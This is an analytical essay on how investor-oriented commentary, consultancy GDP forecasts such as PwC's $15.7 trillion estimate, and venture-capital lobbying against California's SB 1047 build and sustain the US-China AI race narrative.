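# How Investor-Oriented Commentary Builds and Sustains the AI Race Narrative

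## What the AI race narrative claims and who writes about it for investors

In the AI race narrative, artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest between nations, nearly always the United States and China, with a finish line, a winner and a large penalty for coming second. Politicians and AI companies tell this story, and so do many people who write for investors, including bank analysts, consultants, fund managers, research firms and financial journalists. Some of these writers, or their employers, earn more when readers believe in the race, though that does not show that the story is false.

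InvestorPlace's unsigned January 2026 newsletter, *How to Profit From the Government-Backed AI Moonshot*, contains nearly all of the AI race narrative. It describes the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that brings federal agencies, universities and technology firms together on AI research, as a mobilisation "to win the AI race against China". It calls the race to superintelligence "the only game that truly matters" and notes with approval that officials are bulldozing regulatory hurdles. It tells readers they have a "narrow window" to buy before the government reveals its funding priorities in February, and closes by inviting subscribers to a broadcast about the opportunity.

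### Five claims in one story

The newsletter's author makes five separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

In this narrative, the race is between two countries. JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, likewise calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Yet much of the visible competition is between companies. In Morningstar's *2026 Global Outlook Report*, "AI arms race" means the capital spending of technology giants. The two meanings are easily mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *BlackRock’s Larry Fink predicts AI bankruptcies* that Fink, who heads the world's largest asset manager, called for more AI investment so that the United States would beat China. Fink then quoted the unnamed chief of a large cloud company, who would keep spending even at the risk of overinvesting: "I can't be third." That executive was presumably thinking of other American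 firms.

The finish line is harder to locate. Believers usually put it at AI that far exceeds human ability, because they think whoever gets there first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed by Sweet in *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), sees no finish line and expects the two countries to be "constantly racing". Researchers who model the race sometimes have to assume a finish line. The baseline model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) ends the dangerous period when the first country reaches a final milestone, and the paper calls this "a substantive termination assumption, not a result of the model".

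The race narrative also includes a claim about what the leader will gain. Frank Holmes, who runs the fund manager U.S. Global Investors, gave the usual version in *Why the U.S.-China AI Arms Race Is Entering a Critical New Phase* (2025): whoever leads will probably influence standards, intelligence, defence and commerce "for decades to come". The claim that time is short may matter more than the others in an investment text, since a reader who can wait has no reason to buy today.

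The policy conclusion is the least settled part of the narrative. One version is deregulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the argument that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Another is containment, in which the United States wins by denying China advanced chips. A third is diffusion, in which the United States wins by having the whole world, including China, depend on American chips and software. Containment and diffusion require opposite rules for chip sales, though both assume the same race.

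Many investment writers don't accept every part of the race narrative. Casey, Kwan and colleagues, writing for the asset manager Capital Group in *U.S. vs. China*, think the race may favour coexistence over one clear winner. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments also considers a single lasting winner unlikely.

### When the leader takes nearly everything

Most of the urgency in the AI race narrative rests on the prize, and so on the incentives to build fast. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes people building AI very fast from a situation in which building fast is the best selfish move. In Grace's comparison, chess champions can play hard in a hall where every prize is for checkers.

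Economists have a fairly good explanation of winner-take-all markets, where a small lead brings nearly all the reward. Arthur's *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996) names three mechanisms. High-tech products cost a lot to design and little to copy. Many become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. And people who have learned to use a product prefer to stay with it.

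Arthur illustrates falling unit costs with Windows. The first disk cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3, so the average cost is $53 a copy for a firm that sells one million copies and $8 for a firm that sells ten million. At a price of $10, the larger firm makes money while the smaller loses $43 a copy. The larger firm can spend its profit on the next version, which reinforces its lead. But Arthur thought such a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave of technology.

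In *Debunking the 'Network Effects' Bogeyman*, the economists Evans and Schmalensee (2017) collected cases in which market leaders lost their lead. A trade magazine called eBay "unstoppable" in 2001, but by 2016 its net revenue was about 7% of Amazon's. Orkut was India's most popular social network in 2006, when Facebook entered the country with no users, but four years later Facebook led. Evans and Schmalensee attribute these losses to people being able to use several online services at once, try a new one for free and gradually switch. Each departure gives others a reason to leave, so the network effect works in reverse.

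So far, AI models look more like Orkut than Windows. Furman points out that one person can use ChatGPT while a friend uses Claude, and that switching is fairly easy, although AI companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect of firms hoping to dominate everything. But according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a business that learns one model's strengths and failures has to relearn them for a rival's, although published tools reduce that work. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) adds that scarce data, talent and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) keep newcomers out, while rapid progress prevents stable dominance among existing firms. On this evidence, the most likely result is a few large firms whose ranking keeps changing.

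A country does not need a market monopoly to gain from a lead. Furman compares frontier models to ever faster cars, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour is irrelevant to most drivers. In cybersecurity and military espionage, however, Furman thinks the second best "just may not work". The better case for a large first prize is therefore military and has little to do with network effects.

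A standard formula from the economics of contests makes the disagreement exact. Let the leader's capability be *x* and the follower's *y*. The leader's share of the prize is *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ), where *r* measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose the leader is 10% ahead:

| Decisiveness (*r*) | Leader's share of the prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 99% |

Commentators who write that coming second means losing everything assume a very high *r*, generally without saying so. They also assume that the lead lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that learns from the leader and so closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If that fraction were 10% and nothing else changed, a 10-point gap would fall below 3 points within a year. If being ahead instead helped the leader widen the gap by 10% a month, it would reach about 31 points after a year.

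The size of the prize for winning the AI race affects safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Its "winner's advantage" runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is winner-takes-all. As this advantage falls, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower estimated cost of losing control. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm would rather stop if its rival also stops. Its main example uses a related formula to divide the prize into shares. Overstating the prize therefore makes restraint look less reasonable than it is.

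### Who writes, and who pays

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish ratings and price targets for their firms' clients. The clients pay through trading commissions and other business, and banks also earn fees when companies raise money. The AI build-out supplies a lot of that business. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Bank of America analyst's count that five large technology companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with a yearly average of $28 billion over the previous five years. Spending on this scale looks unavoidable to readers who believe America must win a race. Some analysts are more cautious. Evercore ISI, for example, called the drain on the companies' cash a "red flag" for their valuations. US rules require analysts to disclose certain conflicts of interest.

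Consultancies sell advice, including advice on adopting AI, so they profit when clients believe that waiting is dangerous. Business Chief's *Why did Blackrock CEO Larry Fink Open Davos with a Warning?* (2026) reported that PwC's global chairman, Mohamed Kande, called 2026 a "decisive year" and said the gap between companies that profit from AI and the rest would "widen quickly for those that don't act". Kande was describing a race between companies, but a consultancy with government clients can also promote the idea of a race between countries.

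Venture capitalists and hedge fund managers typically take a yearly fee on the money they manage and a share of the gains. An essay can bring them clients, raise the price of what they own and, if officials read it, change the rules for the companies in their portfolios. Other fund managers' income depends mainly on the size of their funds. Fink made the March remarks at BlackRock's infrastructure summit, where he was more worried about losing to China than about overspending, according to Semafor's *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI ‘bankruptcies’* (2026).

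The disclosures in Holmes's articles can leave readers unsure what the firm holds. Holmes wrote in the 2025 article that the firm held the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks in a fund as of September 30, but according to the notice at the foot of the article, none of the firm's accounts held it on that date. This is probably a template error, but the reader cannot tell which statement is right. *Nations Are Spending Billions to Make Their Own Sovereign AI* (Holmes, 2026) opens with a White House line about the benefits of having the largest AI ecosystem, cites a McKinsey estimate of a $500–600 billion market, and ends by promoting HIVE Digital Technologies, a seller of AI computing that Holmes refers to as "we".

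Research firms sell reports and subscriptions to companies and investors. They need to name a clear leader in the race, but it can be either side. HFS Research (2026) says China's infrastructure strategy is winning, which may sell better than reassurance. Investment newsletters such as InvestorPlace's fall between paid research and journalism.

Financial media earn money from advertising, subscriptions and events, all of which depend on attention, and a race provides news every week. They also pass on other people's commentary. Holmes's 2026 article appeared on the education site of Interactive Brokers, a broker that earns money when customers trade, with a notice below it that it was not a recommendation.

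### From China's 2017 plan to the 2021 commission

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed think tanks that influenced US chip policy.) Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and *Wired* and other outlets soon wrote about a new arms race.

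The phrase came from the naval rivalry of the late 19th century and from the Cold War, when governments could count ships and missiles. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, objects that AI has no equivalent count, and that so many statistics are available that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Companies were using the story by 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, traces the same argument through later fights over data protection and antitrust bills.

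In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the AI race narrative an official text. Congress had set up the commission under Eric Schmidt, an investor and former chief executive of Google. Schmidt knew the theory of self-reinforcing leads first-hand. Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* page quotes him as saying that Sun Microsystems, where he was then chief technology officer, launched the Java programming language on Arthur's ideas. The 15 commissioners included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*. All three companies sell cloud computing.

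In the opening letter of NSCAI's *Final Report*, Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that America "must win the AI competition" with China and that the country's "room for maneuver is shrinking". They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called "a modest down payment", and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing.

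### How a story can help make itself true

The economist Robert Shiller argued in *Narrative Economics* (2019) that stories about the economy spread from person to person much as diseases do, and that they change what people buy, build and invest in. Sociologists of expectations such as Harro van Lente describe a similar process in technology, in which a promise attracts money and allies, other people plan around it, and eventually failing to pursue it looks irresponsible. By this reasoning, an AI company that believes in a race spends more, its rivals see the spending as proof of a race, and they spend more too. Governments can reinforce each other's belief in a race in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China, even if it is not racing now, will feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh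 (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already treated the rhetoric as a risk separate from any actual race. Events also affect the narrative, since real Chinese advances make it more popular, and it can draw in so much money that a crash follows and discredits it.

### Four steps from a claim to a decision

A commentator's influence on policy can be broken into four steps:

1. The commentator publishes a claim.
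2. Officials cite it.
3. Officials give it as a reason for a decision.
4. Without the claim, the decision would have been different.

Documents are usually enough to establish the first three. Citations appear in hearing transcripts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes how industry witnesses in the Senate's 2023–24 hearings tied unfettered AI development to American values, and how several senators then took up the connection. Stated reasons appear in texts such as the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

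No document records what officials would have done if they had never encountered the claim. Export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips and related equipment abroad, show why this matters. The 2021 commission asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping ones in October 2022. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, traces the key work to a small group of officials and researchers, one of whom, Jason Matheny, had worked at the commission. The report may have persuaded the government, or it may be that people who already held the view carried it from one job to the next and would have acted on it without the report.

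Officials can also choose a policy first and look for respectable reasons afterwards, and commentators borrow from officials, as Holmes did from the White House. Drafts, dates, later testimony from participants, and cases where a claim reached officials but went no further can all narrow the possibilities. Transformer, drawing on reporting in *The New Yorker*, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

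## PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast and the GDP estimates that followed (2017–2026)

The AI race narrative depends on a large prize, and in June 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC put a dollar figure on it. *Sizing the prize* estimated that AI could make the world's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) up to 14% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. The extra $15.7 trillion was more than China and India then produced together. The report projected the largest gain for China, well ahead of North America. Later forecasts range from less than a tenth of PwC's percentage to three times as much, and White House economists were still citing the firm in January 2026.

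### How PwC reached $15.7 trillion

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the fullest account of the method. It starts with productivity, combining the firm's earlier study of which jobs AI could automate with a new statistical analysis of the link between AI and output per worker.

PwC then estimated how much AI would improve the things people buy. Its specialists worked with Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to rate nearly 300 uses of AI and build the AI Impact Index, which scored product lines on five criteria, including how far AI could raise quality, tailor a product to its buyer and save the buyer time. These scores were expert judgements, which the economists had to convert into numbers that a model could use. Quality was the hardest to convert because they found little quantitative research on it.

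Finally they estimated how fast each region would adopt AI and fed everything into a computable general equilibrium model, a simulated world economy in which households, firms and governments buy and sell, and prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. PwC's version used trade data for 57 sectors and 140 countries. The economists compared a run with AI to a baseline without it. Such a model captures knock-on effects that a simple sum would miss. If AI makes cars cheaper, for example, people buy more cars, carmakers need more steel, and steelworkers' wages change. But the model can't correct a mistaken input estimate of how much AI helps.

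In the baseline, the world economy grows from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, or roughly 3% a year. With AI, growth is a little under 4%. Of the extra $15.7 trillion in 2030, $6.6 trillion comes from productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumption. The consumption gains arrive later because new firms must first enter the market with better products, competition must lower prices, and people must buy more, so productivity still accounts for about 55% of the gains over the whole period.

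PwC printed a caveat beside its regional results, under the heading "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction". It warned that trade wars, financial crashes or other shocks could cancel the gains, so they might not show up in growth figures. The baseline also assumed that technology would keep improving at its historical pace, so some of AI's contribution might only replace the fading contribution of older technologies. In that case, GDP in 2030 could look much like the baseline. The firm asked readers to treat the total as the potential "size of the economic prize".

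The 2018 report also tested the estimate under three other assumptions. If every region took until 2040 to reach the level of AI use first projected for 2030, the gain in 2030 fell to $11.2 trillion. Later but steeper adoption gave $14.2 trillion, and a 35% smaller consumer benefit from better products gave $15.2 trillion. The $15.7 trillion figure is therefore the top of PwC's own range. None of the tests changed how much AI was assumed to raise a worker's output, which is the assumption PwC's sharpest critics dispute.

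### How a sales document became a national scoreboard

PwC wrote *Sizing the prize* for companies. The subtitle asks what AI is worth "for your business", and the race it describes is between firms, whose early movers could eventually make their advantage "unassailable". But the report also contains a map titled "Which regions will gain the most from AI?", with these results for 2030:

| Region | Gain as a share of GDP | Gain in dollars |
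|---|---|---|
| China | 26.1% | $7.0 trillion |
| North America | 14.5% | $3.7 trillion |
| Southern Europe | 11.5% | $0.7 trillion |
| Developed Asia | 10.4% | $0.9 trillion |
| Northern Europe | 9.9% | $1.8 trillion |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | 5.6% | $1.2 trillion |
| Latin America | 5.4% | $0.5 trillion |

In its 2018 report, PwC attributed China's lead in this table mainly to low starting productivity, which leaves more room for improvement, and to a push to install AI on a large scale. It also expected new entrants to cut prices more in China than elsewhere because competition there was weaker. Its 2017 report also cited China's large manufacturing sector and high rate of reinvested profit. PwC considered North America more ready to use AI and expected it to gain faster at first, so China's lead in the table is not a technological one.

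The dollar gains also depend on how large each economy would have been without AI. Dividing them by the percentage gains gives a 2030 baseline of about $27 trillion for China and $25–26 trillion for North America, so China was ahead in PwC's model even without AI. Since China's GDP was about $11 trillion in 2016, that baseline required more than 6% growth a year until 2030. Official Chinese growth has been around 5% or lower since 2022. If China's economy without AI were smaller than the baseline, the $7.0 trillion gain would be too high even if the 26% were right.

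In its 2017 report, PwC promised to test what would happen if particular countries adopted AI faster or slower than expected. The three tests summarised in 2018 applied to all regions together, so it is unsurprising that the firm found a "negligible" effect on how the gains were distributed. The tests did little to check the ranking of countries, which was the part of the forecast most useful to the race narrative.

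The setting and press coverage encouraged people to read the forecast in national terms. PwC launched the report at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, and the World Economic Forum (2017) summarised the regional results under the question "Who benefits?" China Daily's headline, *China to reap rewards of AI economic boost* (2017), presented the results as good news for the country. China's State Council published its national AI plan a few weeks later, but the timing alone is not evidence of influence, since a plan of that scope takes longer than that to write.

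PwC also dropped the qualification from its forecast when publicizing it. Its report said that GDP "could be up to" 14% higher, but its press release said that GDP "will be 14% higher". The trade press followed the release in using firmer wording. The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017) says that AI "will add" more than $15 trillion, and fDi Intelligence's *PwC AI is a global economy game changer* says that PwC "predicts" the 14%.

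### Acemoglu's much smaller number

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which reached a far lower figure with a calculation short enough to do by hand. It uses a result in economics known as Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy made up of tasks it would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He took the share from two studies. One implied that AI could help with about 19.9% of US work, measured by its weight in the economy. The other, on computer vision, suggested that only about 23% of such tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Together these give 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images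 or code, labour savings averaged about 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Firms would also buy more equipment, which raises the estimated gain in GDP to between 0.9% and 1.6%.

Much of the gap with PwC comes from what the two calculations count. PwC's $9.1 trillion from consumption is about 8% of baseline GDP, and Acemoglu's formula has no counterpart for it, since cheaper tasks are its only source of gain. That item alone accounts for about three-fifths of the difference. PwC's productivity gain, taken separately, is about 5.8% of GDP. Changing Acemoglu's inputs shows what it would take to reach that figure:

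| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's estimate) | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 19.9% (firms automate every task AI can help with) | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 19.9% | 28.8% (twice the saving) | 5.7% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% |

PwC's productivity estimate therefore resembles a scenario in which firms use AI wherever it helps and save twice as much as in the early experiments. That would be very fast adoption, but it isn't absurd. PwC also defined AI more broadly, including robots and self-driving vehicles.

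Acemoglu's 23% is probably now the most outdated figure. It came from computer-vision systems at early-2020s prices, and AI has since become much cheaper and able to do many more kinds of work. His calculation also leaves out new scientific discoveries and largely sets aside new products, because he expected them to matter little within ten years. A reader who expects AI to speed up research has good reason to think 0.66% is too low. But PwC's economists did not model faster research either, so this objection does not show that their forecast is right.

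### McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PwC's second forecast

McKinsey's research institute estimated in 2018 that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030. After the release of ChatGPT, *The economic potential of generative AI* (McKinsey, 2023) put the value of generative AI at $2.6–4.4 trillion a year by adding up estimates for dozens of specific business uses. This means that the economy would eventually be that much larger each year, not that the gain would grow by a further $4.4 trillion every year. In a world economy of about $107 trillion, that is a gain of 2.4–4.1%, well below the gain PwC forecast.

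In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. By Acemoglu's formula, a gain that large would require, for example, a 28% cost saving on about a quarter of all tasks. Goldman's economists had estimated that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. In June 2024 the bank also gave space to the opposite view, publishing an issue of its research series titled *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* that included an interview with Acemoglu.

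PwC returned to the subject in April 2025 with a new model and a forecast for 2035. This time the result was a range, from a gain of about 1% to about 15%. In the methodology for PwC's *Value in motion*, the modellers wrote that they had aimed "not to produce a singular prediction" and described three scenarios:

- In "Trust-Based Transformation", countries coordinate, and about two-thirds of companies use AI fully responsibly. The gain is about 15%.
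- In "Tense Transition", regions and nations build separate technology systems and lose the economies of global scale. The gain is about 8%.
- In "Turbulent Times", about two-thirds of companies do no more for responsible AI than the law requires. The gain is about 1%.

PwC's scenarios assume that rival national systems roughly halve the gain compared with cooperation, and that careless use nearly eliminates it. The model also assumes slightly stronger government regulation of AI in the best scenario and slightly weaker regulation in the worst. The race narrative, by contrast, usually treats caution as slowing growth and national rivalry as speeding it up.

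These are assumptions, though, so the model can't be evidence for them. The modellers set the mix of responsible and reckless companies after discussions with PwC's own specialists. They rated the strength of each link in the model in "T-shirt" sizes, each twice as strong as the one below, so an extra-large effect was sixteen times as strong as an extra-small one. The simulated companies did not interact, so the model left out competition and can't show whether racing helps or hurts.

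The baseline was also rough. To avoid counting AI twice, the modellers cut expected growth by 20%, a figure they called an estimate from the literature. They reduced GDP further for climate damage, using a 2024 paper in *Nature* that the journal later retracted. PwC disclosed the retraction in a December 2025 update and said it would not change the relative results of the three scenarios.

### Published methods and what the firms sell

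The best defence of these forecasts is that they were fairly transparent. PwC described its 2017 result as a potential gain and published a technical report with sensitivity tests. In 2025 it offered three scenarios and listed the weaknesses of each stage of the model. Outsiders can use this material to find the problems described above, which is more than most investment commentary allows. A scenario that never comes true may also be useful to a company deciding whether to buy AI software.

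The caveats, however, make the forecasts very hard to check. PwC's 14% is the difference between two simulations of world GDP in 2030, one with AI and one without. If actual GDP is far lower than PwC's total, the firm can point to a trade war or a pandemic and say that GDP would have been lower still without AI. This is a legitimate feature of such models, but it means that a number with no clear test can circulate for years. The problem is worse for a race between countries, because nobody can observe how China would have fared without AI.

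PwC sells advice on strategy, technology and responsible AI, and it was open about the commercial purpose of its 2017 report. It said the series was meant to help companies build "a clear and compelling business case for AI investment", and told readers that "Doing nothing is not a feasible option". The one-page summary, *Sizing the prize* (2017), carried the name of PwC's Digital Services business. PwC went further in the 2018 report, writing, "We are using these insights to help our clients".

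A careful reader could therefore see that the forecast was also marketing. Still, this is weaker disclosure than bank analysts have to give. The US rules on analysts' conflicts of interest do not cover a consultancy's economic research, and none of the sentences above amounts to a warning that the publisher earns more if the reader believes the estimate. The marketing purpose was also easiest to see in the original report, since people who came across the number in a news story or a government table usually saw only a firm's name and a percentage.

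### The forecasts in testimony

On 18 July 2023 Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, testified at a US House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI in warfare. He said generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, "according to one recent study". The written version of his testimony, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (Kitchen, 2023), attributed the study to McKinsey, but he did not tell listeners that a consultancy had produced it.

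Kitchen argued that the United States had spent too little on its military and that growth from AI could pay for a stronger one. But McKinsey's figure was for the whole world, so China would receive part of any gain and could spend it on its own forces. In PwC's 2017 table, China's share of the gain was nearly twice North America's. No speaker in the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), mentioned PwC or the "$16 trillion" its forecast is often rounded to.

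Kitchen's testimony also praised the controls on chip sales to China and proposed limits on Chinese use of cloud services as the next step. The written statement called the European Union's proposed AI Act "overly prescriptive". The testimony used the McKinsey estimate to make the stakes look large, but the estimate supports neither position, because a large worldwide gain from AI is compatible with strict chip controls or none, and with heavy or light regulation.

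Members of Congress at the hearing repeated figures on military spending, but none repeated the trillions. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, testified that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government. He also told members that the Pentagon was a Scale customer. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had already said that China spent almost ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the US did. Representatives Rich McCormick and Elissa Slotkin repeated one or both ratios in their questions. Before the hearing closed, the chairman, Mike Gallagher, entered into the record an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

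In terms of the four steps of influence, the McKinsey estimate had reached officials through a witness, but at this hearing they did not cite it or give it as a reason for a decision. The hearing is one case, and growth forecasts appear elsewhere in Congress, including some from sources other than consultancies. A year later, Thierer (2024) cited research on whether AI could cause explosive growth, including a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in testimony to the Joint Economic Committee titled *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*.

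### The White House paper of January 2026

Officials did cite the forecasts in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The Council advises the US president. Its paper asks whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and quotes President Trump's declaration about the AI race that "America is going to win it". The authors collected nine estimates of AI's effect on the level of GDP. Among them were a 2025 projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and a 2024 paper by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements. These six show the spread:

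| Estimate | Gain in GDP | Period | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | US |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years | US |
| McKinsey (2023) | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | World |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years | World |
| PwC (2025) | 1–15% | 10 years | World |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20–45% | 10 years | US |

The Council cites a 2010 estimate that the whole information technology revolution had raised US GDP by about 14%. PwC's 2017 forecast implied a gain of about the same size for the world economy in 13 years.

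PwC's range is 1 to 15% in the Council's table, but the text gives it as "8 to 15 percent" and places PwC among the high estimates. The shorter range leaves out "Turbulent Times", PwC's scenario in which AI adds almost nothing to GDP because companies use it recklessly. This may be a slip, or the Council may have thought the worst case unlikely. The omission matters in a paper that lists deregulation among the administration's means of achieving "American AI dominance". PwC's 15% assumes slightly more regulation, as well as cooperation between countries.

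The authors also judged the forecasts against current spending. They wrote that AI-related investment had raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates", presumably Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's.

The two numbers measure different things, so this inference does not hold. Acemoglu estimated how much more the economy could produce by using AI. The 1.3% is spending on building it, which counts towards GDP whether or not anyone benefits. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre domestically and never switches it on, GDP that year is still $10 billion higher, but productivity has not improved. Once construction stops, the boost disappears. The Council acknowledges in a footnote that the 1.3% comes before any productivity gains, and elsewhere notes that past technologies took decades to pay off. Both points count against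 using six months of investment to reject a ten-year forecast.

The arithmetic is also doubtful. Six months of growth at an annualised 1.3% raises GDP by only about 0.65%, which is below even Acemoglu's lowest figure. American companies also import many of their chips, and imports do not add to US GDP.

Investment provides some indirect evidence. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars presumably expect a return, and they know more about their products than most economists do. If AI investment stays far above what Acemoglu assumed, the part of his estimate that depends on new equipment will need to rise. But companies may also spend out of fear of falling behind. Larry Fink quoted a cloud executive who was ready to overinvest rather than come third. To the extent that belief in the race drives the spending, the spending can't confirm how large the economic gains will be.

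The nine estimates neither support nor refute the claim that makes the AI race seem decisive, which is that the first country to build superintelligence will take everything. They are reasonable guesses about the value of a widely shared technology, and nearly all of them assume that AI will replace only part of human labour. The exception is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. The Council largely leaves that possibility out of its analysis.

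The Council's paper is clear evidence for the second of the four steps, since government economists cited PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs. It is weak evidence for the third, because the Trump administration had published its AI Action Plan six months earlier, in July 2025, and the paper ends by reviewing measures the president was already taking.

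## Andreessen Horowitz and the campaign against AI safety laws (2023–2026)

Marc Andreessen, whose essay is in the record of the July 2023 House hearing, runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, with Ben Horowitz. In a letter to a California senator, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Laws that make AI more expensive to build can lower the value of those investments. Between 2023 and 2026 the firm fought such a law in California, supported a federal ban on state AI rules and paid for election campaigns. It cited the threat from China throughout, but the official explanation of its biggest win does not mention China.

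### The argument of "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reported that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. In most of the essay, he argues for AI's benefits and responds to common fears, from job losses to human extinction. He discusses China last and calls it probably the scariest risk of all.

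Andreessen wrote that China's Communist Party uses AI to control its own people and intends to spread that system abroad through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. American safety rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If leadership in AI brings lasting power, each delay makes it more likely that an authoritarian government will set the terms for everyone else, a drawback that supporters of safety rules tend to leave out. Andreessen proposed following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy of "We win, they lose."

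Whether an AI safety rule is worth having depends on how much it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, how much it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, and how bad each outcome would be. For someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad, a rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and raises the risk of Chinese dominance by one point is worth having. Andreessen reached the opposite conclusion partly because he thought it a category error to imagine AI deciding to kill humanity. On that view, the rule barely lowers the chance of catastrophe, so almost any increase in the chance of Chinese dominance outweighs its benefit. A reader who takes the danger seriously can accept everything he wrote about China and still want the rule.

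The argument also depends on Chinese companies being free of rules that slow them. But at the July 2023 hearing, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI testified that China had just required AI to follow socialist values, and that he expected its government to hold back language models because they are so hard to censor.

Andreessen may believe his argument about China, but he had also noticed that it was his most effective one. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, Mollman (2023) reported Andreessen's account of two conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington. In the first, the person wants to punish technology companies. When Andreessen brings up China, the same person wants those companies to succeed. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets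 it done.

Six weeks after the essay was published, Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee chairman, added it to the hearing record and read out its lines about China and Reagan, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. Committees routinely accept such requests, so this is evidence of little more than that one influential chairman liked the essay. Members and witnesses at the hearing didn't adopt Andreessen's position on safety. Gallagher asked how the Pentagon could lead on the "guardrails" that voters wanted. Wang, who also wanted America to win, proposed testing every AI system the Pentagon buys. His company built testing platforms, so he had a commercial interest in that proposal too.

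### SB 1047 and the website

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the first serious American attempt to make AI developers test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take steps against disasters such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon, hire an outside auditor and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. The state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power, or up to 30% for repeat violations.

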